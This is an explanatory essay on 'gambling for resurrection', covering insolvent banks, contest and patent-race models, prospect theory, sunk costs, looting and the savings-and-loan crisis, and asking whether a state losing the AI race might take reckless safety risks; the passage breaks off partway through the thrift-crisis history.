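# Gambling for resurrection: whether actors facing defeat take reckless risks, and what this implies for a state losing the AI race

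## What gambling for resurrection is

Gambling for resurrection is taking a high-variance bet, one whose possible outcomes spread widely around their average, because it offers the best chance of escaping an otherwise likely defeat. The bet often has a poor average return, so an actor in a comfortable position would turn it down. If it fails, other people usually bear much of the loss. Economists developed the idea to explain what the owners of failing banks do with other people's money. Political scientists later applied it to heads of state whose hold on office depends on the outcome of a war. By the same reasoning, a state that believes it is losing the AI race might accept dangers that it would refuse if it were ahead.

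### An insolvent bank

A bank takes deposits, which it owes back, and uses the money to make loans and investments, which are its assets. Whatever the assets are worth beyond the deposits belongs to the bank's owners. In many countries a public insurer promises to repay depositors if the bank cannot. The owners also have limited liability, which means that if the bank fails, they lose their stake but owe nothing more, and other people bear the remaining losses.

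Suppose a bank owes depositors 100, all of it insured, and bad loans have cut its assets to 96. The safe option is to collect what it can and close. Depositors then get 96 from the bank and 4 from the insurer, and the owners get nothing. The owners could instead put everything into a property venture that has a 30% chance of leaving the bank with assets worth 120 and a 70% chance of leaving it with 70.

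| | Assets | Owners receive | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe course | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Venture succeeds (30%) | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| Venture fails (70%) | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Venture, on average | 85 | 6 | 21 |

The venture lowers the expected value of the assets by 11, from 96 to 85, but raises the owners' expected return from 0 to 6. The insurer's expected loss rises by 17, which is the 11 destroyed plus the 6 the owners gain. The owners can choose the venture without liking risk or miscalculating, because their worst result is zero, which is also what they get for certain by being careful.

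Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, found this division of gains and losses in American savings-and-loan associations, or "thrifts", the mortgage lenders that failed in large numbers in the 1980s. If an insolvent thrift's risky investment paid off, the owners kept the gains and the thrift might become solvent again. If the investment failed, the federal insurer, and ultimately taxpayers, bore the extra loss.

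### The conditions

An actor gambles for resurrection when five conditions hold: it is likely to be defeated on its present course, its possible loss is limited, success would bring a large reward, a riskier option exists, and nobody stops it.

Without the prospect of defeat, the owners would refuse the gamble. Suppose the bank has assets of 130 instead of 96, and the venture still adds 24 or subtracts 26. The owners now have 30 if they play safe and an average of 19 if they gamble, because even the bad outcome leaves enough to repay depositors, so the whole expected loss of 11 falls on the owners. But an actor close to insolvency can have the same incentive to gamble as one that is already insolvent. At these odds, the owners prefer the venture whenever their stake is below about 10.3, so the owners of a bank with assets of 105, which could still repay everyone, would already be tempted.

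The floor on the owners' losses matters just as much. If the law made the owners pay any shortfall themselves, the safe course would cost them 4 and the venture would cost them 15 on average, so they would choose the safe course. Bank regulators cannot usually remove limited liability, but they can make owners put more of their own money into the bank. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz show in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* that such capital requirements reduce the incentive to gamble by putting the owners' equity at risk. But they also find that the requirements reduce the bank's franchise value, roughly what the right to stay in business is worth, which gives the owners less reason to be prudent.

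The size of the reward matters less in the bare example than it seems, because owners with nothing to lose would accept a 30% chance of any gain. Real owners and managers still have something to lose, such as a reputation, a career, or a clean legal record, and the reward has to outweigh the risk to those. If gambling caused the owners a loss equivalent to 2 whether or not it succeeded, a 30% chance of success would be worth taking only if success brought them more than 6.7.

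A riskier option helps a losing actor only if it offers some chance of avoiding defeat. A bet that left the bank with either 90 or 99 would be riskier than the safe course but useless to the owners, since neither outcome covers the 100 owed to depositors. Whether a useful bet is available depends partly on rules. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab*, point to two American laws of the early 1980s that let thrifts make new kinds of loans and investments, and so gave insolvent thrifts more ways to gamble.

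In the example, the insurer has every reason to intervene, because closing the bank today costs it 4 and waiting costs it 21 on average. But in the American case the authorities often waited. Kane and Yu observe that delay let the insurer avoid recording losses that had already happened, which protected the careers of its senior officials. They describe the delay as a gamble by regulators that growth and luck would make insolvent thrifts solvent again. Romer and Weingast place more of the responsibility on Congress, which held back money for closing insolvent thrifts and intervened when regulators proposed to be stricter. They regard this as fairly routine politics, since the thrifts were organized and attentive constituents and the taxpayers were not. Close monitoring may matter more than formal rules. In the model in *Bank Capital and Risk-Taking*, a 1999 Bank of England working paper,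 frequent audits are the main restraint on this kind of gambling, and minimum capital standards have little long-term effect.

These conditions create an incentive to gamble, but other incentives can oppose it. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, list several: managers' dislike of risk and concern for their reputations, the threat that depositors will withdraw their money, conditions in bond contracts, and the value of the bank's franchise. They also find that distressed American banks, on average, reduced their risk. So an actor's position alone is not enough to infer that it will gamble.

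Reckless conduct is also not proof of a gamble. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, distinguish gambling from a strategy in which owners deliberately bankrupt a firm for profit. If the owners can pay themselves more than the firm is truly worth before it fails, they do best by taking the money and leaving the government, as guarantor, with the unpaid debts. If they can only take less than that, they do best by running the firm well. A looted firm need not have been in trouble beforehand, and its owners don't need any of its investments to succeed, whereas a gambler needs success to be possible and worth having. Akerlof and Romer thought that looting better explained much of what happened at the thrifts. Somebody who hopes that a risky loan will be repaid has a reason to check the borrower's application and keep proper records, and many thrifts did neither.

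### From deposit insurance to heads of state

The reasoning predates the term "gambling for resurrection". Ben-David and colleagues trace the theory to Jensen and Meckling's 1976 work on why the owners of distressed firms have little at stake. Economists use "risk-shifting" for the resulting move to riskier projects, which benefits the owners at the creditors' expense. Akerlof and Romer cite a 1978 paper by Robert Merton for the analogy with options. An option to buy an asset at a fixed price gains value as the asset rises above that price, but it can never be worth less than zero. The owners' claim on a bank works the same way, with the deposits as the fixed price.

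It is unclear who coined "gambling for resurrection", but the savings-and-loan crisis made it familiar. According to Romer and Weingast, the *Economic Report of the President* of February 1986 already explained the danger in a chapter on the federal role in credit markets. In it, the Council of Economic Advisers called for reform of deposit insurance, but the administration did not follow the advice. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, described an industry divided into "the living and the living dead" and called the insolvent thrifts that stayed open "zombies". In August 1989, *S&L Regulatory System Still Flawed*, in the Los Angeles Times, summed up the owners' position as "Heads they win; tails the taxpayers lose". By 1993 Akerlof and Romer could list several names for the strategy, including "fourth-quarter football", presumably after the trailing team that tries desperate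 plays near the end of a game.

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke 1994) brought the term into the study of war. It treats a head of state as an agent of citizens who know less than he does about a foreign intervention. The model is close enough to those in banking that Ben-David and colleagues cite the article in a list of models of distressed firms. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) calls it the best-known formal work on leaders' incentives to take risks, but shows that leaders can gamble even when citizens know as much as they do. In its model, a leader keeps office if more than half of the people whose support he needs stay with him. Office is worth 1 to him and removal is worth 0, so a narrow defeat that removes him is no better for him than a rout. This limits the leader's losses as limited liability limits those of a bank's owners, and the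 country bears the further losses, as a deposit insurer does when a bank fails.

Leaders' gambles differ from the bank's in two ways. First, Goemans and Fey let leaders choose among gambles that all have the same average outcome, so a poor average return is not part of what makes a choice a gamble in their model. Second, leaders can create risk themselves, whereas a bank has to find a risky investment. For example, a commander can strip one part of the front of troops to attack on another, or a government can try a weapon with unpredictable effects.

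### Why the question arises for states in an AI race

The AI race is the competition, here mainly between the United States and China, to develop and use the most capable AI first. The leader is the side ahead in capability, and the laggard is the side behind. Much of the competition depends on compute, the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI systems. Training adjusts a model's internal numerical settings, or parameters, through a vast number of calculations, so the most capable models need large clusters of specialized chips for weeks or months. Running a finished model for many users takes more chips. A developer with less compute can train fewer and smaller models, try fewer experiments, and serve fewer customers, although better methods can make up part of the difference. Chip export controls are government limits on selling advanced AI chips, or the machines that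 make them, to a rival state. The United States introduced broad controls against China in October 2022. Their direct purpose is to restrict China's access to advanced computing, including for military use, but they are also likely to widen the gap between leader and laggard.

The banking argument bears on how the laggard responds to the gap. A laggard might shorten its safety testing, put a poorly understood system to military use, or hand important decisions to AI before anyone knows how reliable it is. The laggard catches up or even wins if the bet succeeds, but if it fails, the accident may hurt people in many countries, including the leader's.

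Some of these conditions apply to states better than others. No authority stands above a state as a regulator does above a bank, so there may be nobody with the power to stop it. The limit on losses is much more doubtful, because a state lacks the legal protection that a bank's owners have, and a government that causes a catastrophe at home may lose far more than it would have lost by coming second. It also matters who is choosing, because a ruler afraid of losing office can have limited personal losses even when the population does not.

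Controls that widen the gap could therefore make the laggard more reckless, by convincing its leaders that caution will end in defeat. They could instead make it more cautious, if even a successful gamble would no longer be enough to catch up, like the bank whose best outcome is 99. Or they could leave its appetite for risk largely unchanged, because its government does not see second place as a defeat or because the risks it takes have little to do with the race.

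## Why risk can pay for the side that is losing

The insolvent bank's owners could gain from extra variance because they got nothing whether its assets fell short of its deposits by 4 or by 30. Similarly, in many contests a runner-up gets no more for losing narrowly than for losing by a wide margin. We can calculate how much a losing actor gains from variance, and how low an average return it should accept, for the owners of an indebted firm, a gambler who needs a fixed sum, and a contestant who has to beat a rival. The numbers in the examples below are hypothetical.

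### Equity as an option

Let A be the value of a firm's assets on the day its debt falls due, and D the amount it owes. Because of limited liability, the owners receive

max(A − D, 0),

which means whichever is larger, A − D or zero. On a graph this payoff is flat at zero until A reaches D, and then rises by one for every one that A rises. The bend at D makes it a convex payoff, one that gains more from good outcomes than it loses from equally bad ones. If assets stand exactly at D, a rise of 10 brings the owners 10 and a fall of 10 costs them nothing.

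This is the option payoff mentioned earlier, with D as the fixed price. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling describe shareholders as having the right to buy the firm back from its bondholders for the face value of the debt. The economist Robert Merton made the same comparison in his 1974 model of corporate debt. In a 2004 interview with CFA Magazine, *Model Mind*, he called the two structures "isomorphic", meaning that they have the same form.

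Suppose a firm owes 100 and its assets will be worth 96 on average. If they are certain to be worth 96, the owners get nothing. If they are equally likely to be worth 86 or 106, the owners get 3 on average. If they are equally likely to be worth 66 or 126, the owners get 13 on average. The assets average 96 in all three cases, so the owners' gain comes entirely from the creditors, who get an average of 96 in the first case, 93 in the second and 83 in the third.

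A formula shows how bad a bet the owners would accept. Suppose A follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with average m and standard deviation s. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and measures how far results typically fall from the average. Write d for (m − D)/s, the number of standard deviations by which average assets exceed the debt. The owners' expected payoff is then

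(m − D) × Φ(d) + s × φ(d).

Here Φ(d) is the probability that the firm can pay its debt, and φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d. A small increase in m raises the owners' payoff at the rate Φ(d), and a small increase in s raises it at the rate φ(d), which is always positive. Owners should therefore be willing to give up as much as φ(d)/Φ(d) of average asset value for each extra unit of standard deviation. That amount is about 0.06 for a firm two standard deviations above insolvency, 0.8 for a firm exactly at the point of insolvency, and 2.4 for a firm two standard deviations below it. Even the owners of a sound firm gain slightly from risk, but they would give up much less for it than the owners of a failing firm.

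Jensen and Meckling separate what the owners take from what they destroy. In their example a manager who owns a firm sells bonds and then chooses between two projects that cost the same. Project 2 has the higher variance, and in the case that matters it is also worth less in total. If V is the total value of the firm, B the value of the bondholders' claim and S the value of the owner's claim, then

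S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂).

The owner prefers the inferior project whenever the first bracket, the wealth it takes from creditors, exceeds the second, the wealth it destroys. For the insolvent bank described earlier, the difference is 17 − 11 = 6. The incentive is strongest when owners have put in almost none of their own money. Jensen and Meckling doubt that anyone would lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur had invested $10,000. They compare the entrepreneur's position to playing poker with borrowed money when one's own liability is very small.

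But if bondholders expect the owner to choose project 2, they will pay only B₂ for the bonds, and the owner bears the whole loss of V₁ − V₂. He would be better off if he could bind himself to the safer project before borrowing. Once he has the money, though, he still does best by switching. Insured depositors have little reason to demand such a discount, since they get their money back either way.

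More risk does not always make an option more valuable. In 1973 Merton derived the result that it does, but only under restrictive assumptions about how markets price uncertain payoffs, and *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities* gives a counterexample. Rasmusen (2007) points out that an option may pay most when investors are already wealthy and so value the money less. He also shows that only a special kind of extra risk raises the value of every option, whatever its fixed price. Extra risk helps a firm's owners only if it spreads the possible outcomes to both sides of D, which the bank's bet on 90 or 99 did not do.

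Risk-taking also need not rise steadily as a firm gets weaker. *Essays in Banking Regulation* (Kazemi Manesh, 2011) models a bank that can make its portfolio safer by monitoring it, at a cost. In the one-period version, a bank whose capital falls to a moderate level stops monitoring and takes more risk, because monitoring costs more than the loss it prevents. If its capital falls further, it returns to the safer portfolio, which is more likely to succeed and would still earn enough to save it. It gambles again only in extreme distress, when a safe success would no longer be enough. The reversal disappears in the version with more than one period, so it may not be a general feature of banks. But it shows more clearly than the formula that a bank trying to survive cares mostly about its chance of staying above the threshold for survival.

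### Reaching a fixed target

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied that problem in its simplest form in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. Shepp (2009) retells it as the story of a gambler whom the mafia will kill unless he repays a debt. He has less than he owes and can only get more at a casino, where bets lose money on average. Falling just short is as fatal as losing everything, so he should maximize his chance of repaying the full debt.

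Suppose a gambler needs to reach a target sum and holds a quarter of it, and each bet doubles his stake with probability 45% and loses it otherwise. In bold play, he stakes everything he has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. He has to win twice in a row, first to reach half the target and then to reach all of it, so his chance is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. If he instead stakes a twentieth of the target each time until he reaches it or goes broke, his chance is about 3%.

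| Chance of winning each bet | Bold play | Stakes of 1/20 of the target | Stakes of 1/100 of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20% | 3% | under 0.0001% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 55% | 30% | 64% | 99% |

With a 45% chance of winning each bet, small stakes nearly always ruin the gambler, even though they feel prudent, because he bets so much in total. He finishes with either the whole target or nothing, so his chance of success equals his average final fortune as a share of the target. That average is the quarter he began with, minus 10% of everything he stakes along the way. Under bold play he stakes 0.475 of the target on average and loses about 0.05. If he stakes a twentieth of the target each time, on average he makes about 44 bets, which add up to more than twice the target, and loses nearly all he has.

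When the same 10% is in his favour, he wants to bet as much in total as possible, and small stakes let him do so without going broke early. *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities* (Dubins, 1998) proved for one class of these games that the most timid play is optimal if no bet has less than an even chance of winning. Being short of the target is therefore not a sufficient reason to make large bets. The gambler is equally poor in every row of the table, and his strategy should depend on whether he can expect to gain or lose money by continuing to play.

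Bold play is optimal in an unfavourable game, but Shepp notes that other strategies can do equally well and that its optimality is less obvious than it looks. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that if the casino limits the size of bets, bold play remains optimal when the limit is the target divided by a whole number, but can be suboptimal for some limits in between. The case for bold play is stronger when a second player replaces the casino. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* describes an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player gains by abandoning alone, in which the player facing unfavourable odds bets boldly and the favoured player bets timidly.

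### Beating a rival

In a contest, the target is the rival's result. Suppose the laggard's final result falls short of the leader's by g units on average, and the difference between the two follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The laggard then wins with probability Φ(−g/s). If g is 2 and s is 1, it wins 2.3% of the time.

Now suppose the losing side can take a gamble that doubles the standard deviation to 2 but lowers its average result by half a unit, leaving it 2.5 units behind. Its chance of winning becomes Φ(−1.25), or 10.6%, which is more than four times what it was, even though its average result is worse.

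| Laggard's deficit | Wins if it plays safe | Wins if it gambles | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 23% | +7 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 10.6% | +8.3 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.2% | +1.2 |
| 6 | practically 0 | 0.06% | +0.06 |

The gamble is a mistake for a tied contestant and a worse one for a leader. It would cut the chance of winning for a leader 2 units ahead from 97.7% to 77.3%. A firm's owners, unlike a contestant, do not lose from extra spread that leaves average assets unchanged, however sound the firm, because they keep every additional unit above D. A contestant's prize stops growing once it has won, so a leader gains little from a very good result but could lose its lead after a bad one.

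The table also shows that a laggard should accept worse gambles the further it falls behind, since doubling the standard deviation helps whenever it lowers the average result by less than the deficit. But the benefit of the gamble peaks at a deficit of about 1.5 and then fades. If the contestant also lost something worth 1% of the prize by gambling, such as some of its reputation, gambling would still be well worth doing at a deficit of 2, barely worth doing at 4, and not worth doing at 6.

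A laggard can also make the difference between the two sides' results more variable by using a different method from the leader's. Suppose each side's own result has a standard deviation of 1. If both use the same method and it works equally well or badly for each, a laggard 2 units behind is certain to lose. If they use unrelated methods, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the laggard wins 7.9% of the time. Even if the laggard's method is worse by half a unit on average, it wins 3.9% of the time.

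### When only the laggard should gamble

In these examples, the leader's position was fixed and only the laggard made a choice. When both can choose, each has to account for what the other might do. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives sufficient conditions for an equilibrium in which the leader picks the safe technology and the laggard picks the risky one. He presents this as a formal version of the sporting intuition that the laggard has nothing to lose.

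One requirement is that the rewards level off for players far ahead or far behind. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2004) models two players who can change how much the lead fluctuates but not its average direction. Throughout the race, each player receives a payoff that rises with its position but stays within fixed bounds. Patient players then play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. When the race is close, under a further condition, both take risks and one soon becomes dominant. A close race can therefore be more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Unequal prizes can also encourage risk-taking when contestants start level. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) finds that, for a broad class of costs, such prizes make output higher on average but also riskier. When both sides take risks, the cause may therefore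 be the prize rather than either side being behind.

The average return on the risky option matters more to the leader than to the laggard. In the model in Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, two rivals pay a continuing cost to stay in a winner-take-all race, one in which the first to finish gets the whole prize. Each can advance at a steady speed or take a risky route. Only the side currently ahead can finish, which it does at an unpredictable moment. The equilibria have the following pattern:

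- If the risky route is no faster on average than the safe one, the laggard takes it and the leader does not.
- If it is somewhat faster, the laggard takes it, and the leader does too once its lead is large enough that a little more might make the laggard quit.
- If it is much faster, both take it.

In Liu's model, the laggard takes the risky route however poor the route's average return, until it falls so far behind that it drops out. This result depends largely on the assumption that both sides advance at the same speed on the safe route. A laggard that plays safe against a leader that also plays safe never closes the gap, and it cannot win while it is behind, so it must either gamble or quit. The worse the risky route's average return, the smaller the deficit at which the laggard quits. It keeps gambling for longer when the prize is larger relative to the cost of staying in.

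Whether risk pays also depends on how far a single success can carry the laggard. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a tiny head start can be enough to end the race if the laggard has no way to jump ahead. *Two Ways to the Top* assumes that one success puts the laggard in front, whether it comes from ordinary research or from a "crazy" technology with a lower chance of success. Ordinary research gets more expensive as the laggard falls behind, while the crazy technology costs the same at any distance. A large enough gap therefore makes the laggard switch to the crazy technology, whereas Liu's laggard leaves the race when the gap is large. The two results are compatible because a gamble that can close any gap stays useful however far behind the laggard falls.

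In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000), the laggard may accept a slightly worse research path to be different from the leader, but not a much worse one. Each side has a fixed research budget and two possible paths. For example, two laboratories might be choosing a ceramic for a better superconductor, where a material either works for both or fails for both. A leader who is well ahead wants to take the same path as the laggard, because then the lead survives whatever happens. The laggard wants to take the other path. If one path is slightly more promising, the leader is more likely to take it and the laggard is more likely to take the other, so the gap tends to widen. If one path is much better, both take it.

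Cabral also considers the restriction to two players quite important. In a sailing race between two boats, the leader can protect its position by copying the other boat's course, which is called "covering". With several boats behind on different courses, the leader's best strategy is much more complicated, and he suspects the same is true of research races.

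## Other reasons losing actors take risks, and why some give up

A laggard may take risks for reasons other than gambling for resurrection. Its leaders may find it unbearable to accept a loss, refuse to abandon a project that has already cost a great deal, or be taking the money for themselves. Many laggards instead cut their spending or quit. The explanation matters because it affects what would change the behaviour. If owners had to bear their own losses, those who gamble at other people's expense would have a reason to stop, but those who gamble because losing is painful might carry on.

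### Certain losses

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported how students and university staff answered hypothetical questions about money. One question offered a choice between a certain loss of 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a family, and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The average loss from the gamble is 3,200, but 92% of people chose it. When the question offered gains of the same size instead, 80% took the certain 3,000.

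Nothing limits the loss here, since a gambler who loses pays the full 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky argue that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as what they have now or expected to have. Each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before, so losing 4,000 feels less than a third worse than losing 3,000. People also give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. The convexity in prospect theory is in how losses feel, whereas for a bank's owners it is in what they actually have to pay.

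The two explanations make different predictions when only the description of a choice changes. Somebody gambling for resurrection cares about the final balance, so the description should make no difference. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000, and then to choose between a certain gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. A second group imagined receiving 2,000, and chose between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Both groups were choosing between a final balance of 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. But 84% of the first group took the certain amount, while 69% of the second group gambled.

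Prospect theory also allows for gambles that cannot save the actor who takes them. The insolvent bank's owners had nothing to gain from a bet that would leave the bank with either 90 or 99. But if 99 was more likely, a manager who felt the shortfall as his own loss might still want to take the bet, because it would probably make the loss smaller.

The theory also predicts caution about large but unlikely losses, because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. In the 1979 study, 83% of participants preferred to lose 5 for certain rather than face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. By this reasoning, a laggard that considers disaster very unlikely might be more careful than the odds justify.

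Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated most of the original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries for *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020). Twelve of the 13 comparisons between questions gave the original result, although most effects were smaller. The least reliable result was the switch from caution over gains to risk-seeking over losses, which appeared in 73% of the tests across questions and countries. This tendency is common, but we shouldn't assume every losing leader has it, and hypothetical questions about money differ greatly from decisions about war or technology.

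Outside the laboratory, the best evidence would come from cases where either the consequences of losing or the actor's expectations change. If a government comes to accept second place, prospect theory predicts that it will take fewer risks, even though second place is no better than before. Gambling for resurrection predicts a change in risk-taking only if the consequences change.

### Past spending

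A sunk cost is money that no later decision can recover. It should not affect whether to continue a project, but it often does. For *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running a company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The $10 million project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a similar plane that was faster and cheaper to run. In this group, 85% said they would spend the remaining money to finish the project. Another group was asked whether to spend the last $1 million of their research funds on the same plane, with the same rival, but was not told of any earlier spending on it. Only 17% said yes.

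Escalation of this kind keeps an actor committed to its existing project, whereas an actor gambling for resurrection should drop a failing plan as soon as it finds another with a better chance of success. Cabral's laggard, for example, wants to take a different research path from the leader.

To separate the effect of past spending from gambling for resurrection, we would ideally compare projects with the same prospects but different past spending. Seeing whether a new manager cancels a failing project is less informative. The old manager may have kept it going because of the money already spent, or because he would lose his job if he admitted failure and only a late success would let him keep it. The second motive is a gamble for resurrection with his career at stake. A new manager who escapes the blame has neither motive, so a cancellation doesn't show which one the old manager had.

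### Taking the money

Looting can look like a gamble. Akerlof and Romer describe a thrift that takes short-term deposits and buys long-term bonds when everyone expects interest rates to rise. They use this example to illustrate the principle, and say the strategy was not important in the 1980s.

Suppose a thrift must pay depositors 4% this year and 8% next year, while a two-year bond pays about 6% a year. The owners put in 1, depositors put in 99, and the thrift spends the 100 on these bonds. In the first year it earns about 2 more than it pays depositors. Accounting rules let it treat this as profit, even though the bonds have lost about the same amount in market value. The owners take the 2 as a dividend, which is twice what they put in. In the second year the thrift cannot repay its depositors in full, and the insurer covers a shortfall of about 1. The owners profit from an outcome they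 could foresee from the start, although an observer might call it a bet on interest rates.

A gambler looks for a property developer who might succeed, but Akerlof and Romer explain that a looter looks for an unscrupulous one, who will borrow from the thrift, hand some of the money back as "interest" so that the thrift appears profitable, and later default. Looters also have little reason to control operating costs, whereas waste reduces what a gambler keeps if the bet pays off. Large payments to owners are weaker evidence of looting, because owners who are gambling also benefit from taking out money that creditors would otherwise receive.

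It is hard to measure how common looting is. Akerlof and Romer drew their examples mainly from legal proceedings, which miss looting that was legal or impossible to prosecute. In a national technology programme, the equivalent would be officials or contractors who collect money for projects they never expected to work. Their spending might look like a desperate attempt to catch up, but the remedy would be better auditing, and narrowing the gap with the leader would not necessarily stop the looting.

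### Giving up

The discouragement effect is the tendency of a competitor that has fallen behind to try less because it no longer expects effort to pay off. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) introduces the idea with a race in which running is painful, and more painful at higher speeds. A runner who starts far behind may decide that trying is futile, which lets the leader finish at a comfortable pace.

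*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) analyses two players competing for a single prize. They take turns to pay for progress, and luck has no role. Suppose each step costs 20 and the prize is worth 100 to both players. The leader is two steps from the finish and the laggard is six. The laggard would have to pay 120 to finish, which is more than the prize is worth. If it paid for only part of the distance, the leader could finish for 40 before the laggard moved again. The laggard would then lose whatever it had spent, so it spends nothing.

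Who gives up depends on how far each player is from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is, and how efficiently it turns money into progress. A player that is further from the finish can still make its rival quit if it values the prize much more.

When luck affects progress, the laggard may keep trying, but less hard than the leader. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the laggard, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) likewise finds that the leader does more research in a two-stage race, and that both firms work harder if the laggard catches up.

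Luck helps most if it can put the laggard ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a laggard with no way to jump ahead quits. But a laggard may stay in if research has two stages and it could finish the first before the leader does, or if the leader learns of its spending only after a delay, which gives it time to catch up before the leader can respond. More variance can therefore keep a laggard from giving up, as it does for Liu's laggard, which keeps racing only while the risky route is worth the cost.

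Experiments only partly support these models. Zizzo's 2002 paper, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the 1987 model and found that leaders invested no more than laggards who were close behind. Laggards also kept investing when they were far behind.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found clearer signs of discouragement. In its experiment, 94 people competed in pairs in 470 races. In each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and the first to reach 16 points won the prize. In theory, a player two or more points behind should make no effort, but players who were behind averaged 0.84 in the longer races and 0.96 in the shorter ones, compared with about 1.5 for leaders and 1.7 for players who were level. Some of the trailing players' effort fits the theory, which allows for effort by a player only one point behind. Staying in the race also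 cost little, since an effort of 1 took just 1% of the prize per round.

Discouragement and gambling for resurrection can occur together. A firm that falls behind might halve its research budget and put the rest into one project that will probably fail. To detect both, we would need to measure the firm's spending and the riskiness of its projects separately.

### More effort and more variance

In the earlier contest example, a laggard 2 units behind raised its chance of winning from 2.3% to 10.6% by taking a gamble that made the result more variable. Extra effort reduces the deficit instead. If the same laggard works harder and recovers half a unit, its chance of winning rises from 2.3% to 6.7%.

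Extra effort and gambling both help the laggard, but only extra effort would also help the leader. If the leader is 2 units ahead, an extra half unit raises its chance of winning from 97.7% to 99.4%, whereas the gamble lowers it. One way to identify a gamble is therefore to ask whether the leader would refuse the same option even if it required no resources.

If a laggard doubled its spending on an unchanged plan, this would count only as more effort in Kassab and Xie's experiment. A player who raises its effort from 1 to 2 gains exactly one more point of progress that round, regardless of luck.

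In real research, the effect of extra spending on the spread of outcomes depends on how the money is divided among projects. Suppose each unit of money spent on a project has an even chance of producing 2 units of progress or none, and all the money in the same project succeeds or fails together. Spending 1 unit produces 1 unit of progress on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Spending 2 on the same project doubles both figures. Spending 1 on each of two unrelated projects also doubles the average, but raises the standard deviation only to about 1.4.

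A government that borrows heavily or cuts other programmes deeply to pay for the increase will be worse off if the plan fails. This makes its overall position riskier, even if the technical result is no harder to predict. If the people who decide would bear little of that loss, they are in much the same position as the bank's owners.

The same doubled budget could therefore have several explanations:

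| Explanation | Why the laggard spends more | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary effort | The extra progress is worth its cost | Spending rises when the gap narrows |
| Gambling for resurrection | A larger project offers a way to avoid defeat, and others bear much of the loss if it fails | The laggard switches to a better long shot if it finds one, and spends less if it has to bear the loss |
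| Risk-seeking over losses | Stopping would make a loss certain | Spending falls once the laggard accepts its position, even if the consequences of losing stay the same |
| Sunk costs | The laggard has already spent a great deal on the plan | Projects with equal prospects but lower past costs get no increase |
| Looting | Insiders can take some of the money | Insiders ignore waste and do not care whether the plan works |

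Discouragement would reduce spending, so a doubled budget is evidence that the laggard has not given up. But it is not enough to show that the laggard is gambling. A state that spent twice as much on the same kinds of AI models, and tested and used them as carefully as before, might only be trying harder. The evidence of gambling would be stronger if the state had also switched to a less predictable approach, shortened its tests, or started to rely on systems it did not understand.

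## Undercapitalized banks and savings-and-loans

Banks provide the most direct test of the theory, and American banks report their accounts to regulators every quarter, but the results conflict. In the 1980s, American thrifts lost large sums on the kind of lending that insolvent thrifts had an incentive to try. Over the same years, distressed commercial banks on average shrank, cut their dividends and raised new capital.

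### The savings-and-loan crisis

Thrifts took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as home mortgages, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates rose to record levels around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more, while existing borrowers kept paying the old rates. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the industry made $0.8 billion in 1980 but lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982.

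The mortgages also lost market value. In an FDIC example, a $100,000 loan paying 8% might be worth only $80,000 to a buyer who could earn more elsewhere, but the thrift still owed its depositors the full $100,000. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with assets of $220 billion were insolvent, even by accounts that left out most such losses. Thrifts had made most of these loans while they were healthy, under laws that encouraged them to finance home ownership, so these losses did not come from gambling for resurrection.

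A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but their federal insurer had only $6.3 billion. Many officials believed that the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell, and the Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised thrifts and controlled their insurer, therefore made the thrifts' accounts look healthier. It lowered the capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 3%. It also let a thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss spread the loss over ten years and count the unrecognized part as an asset.

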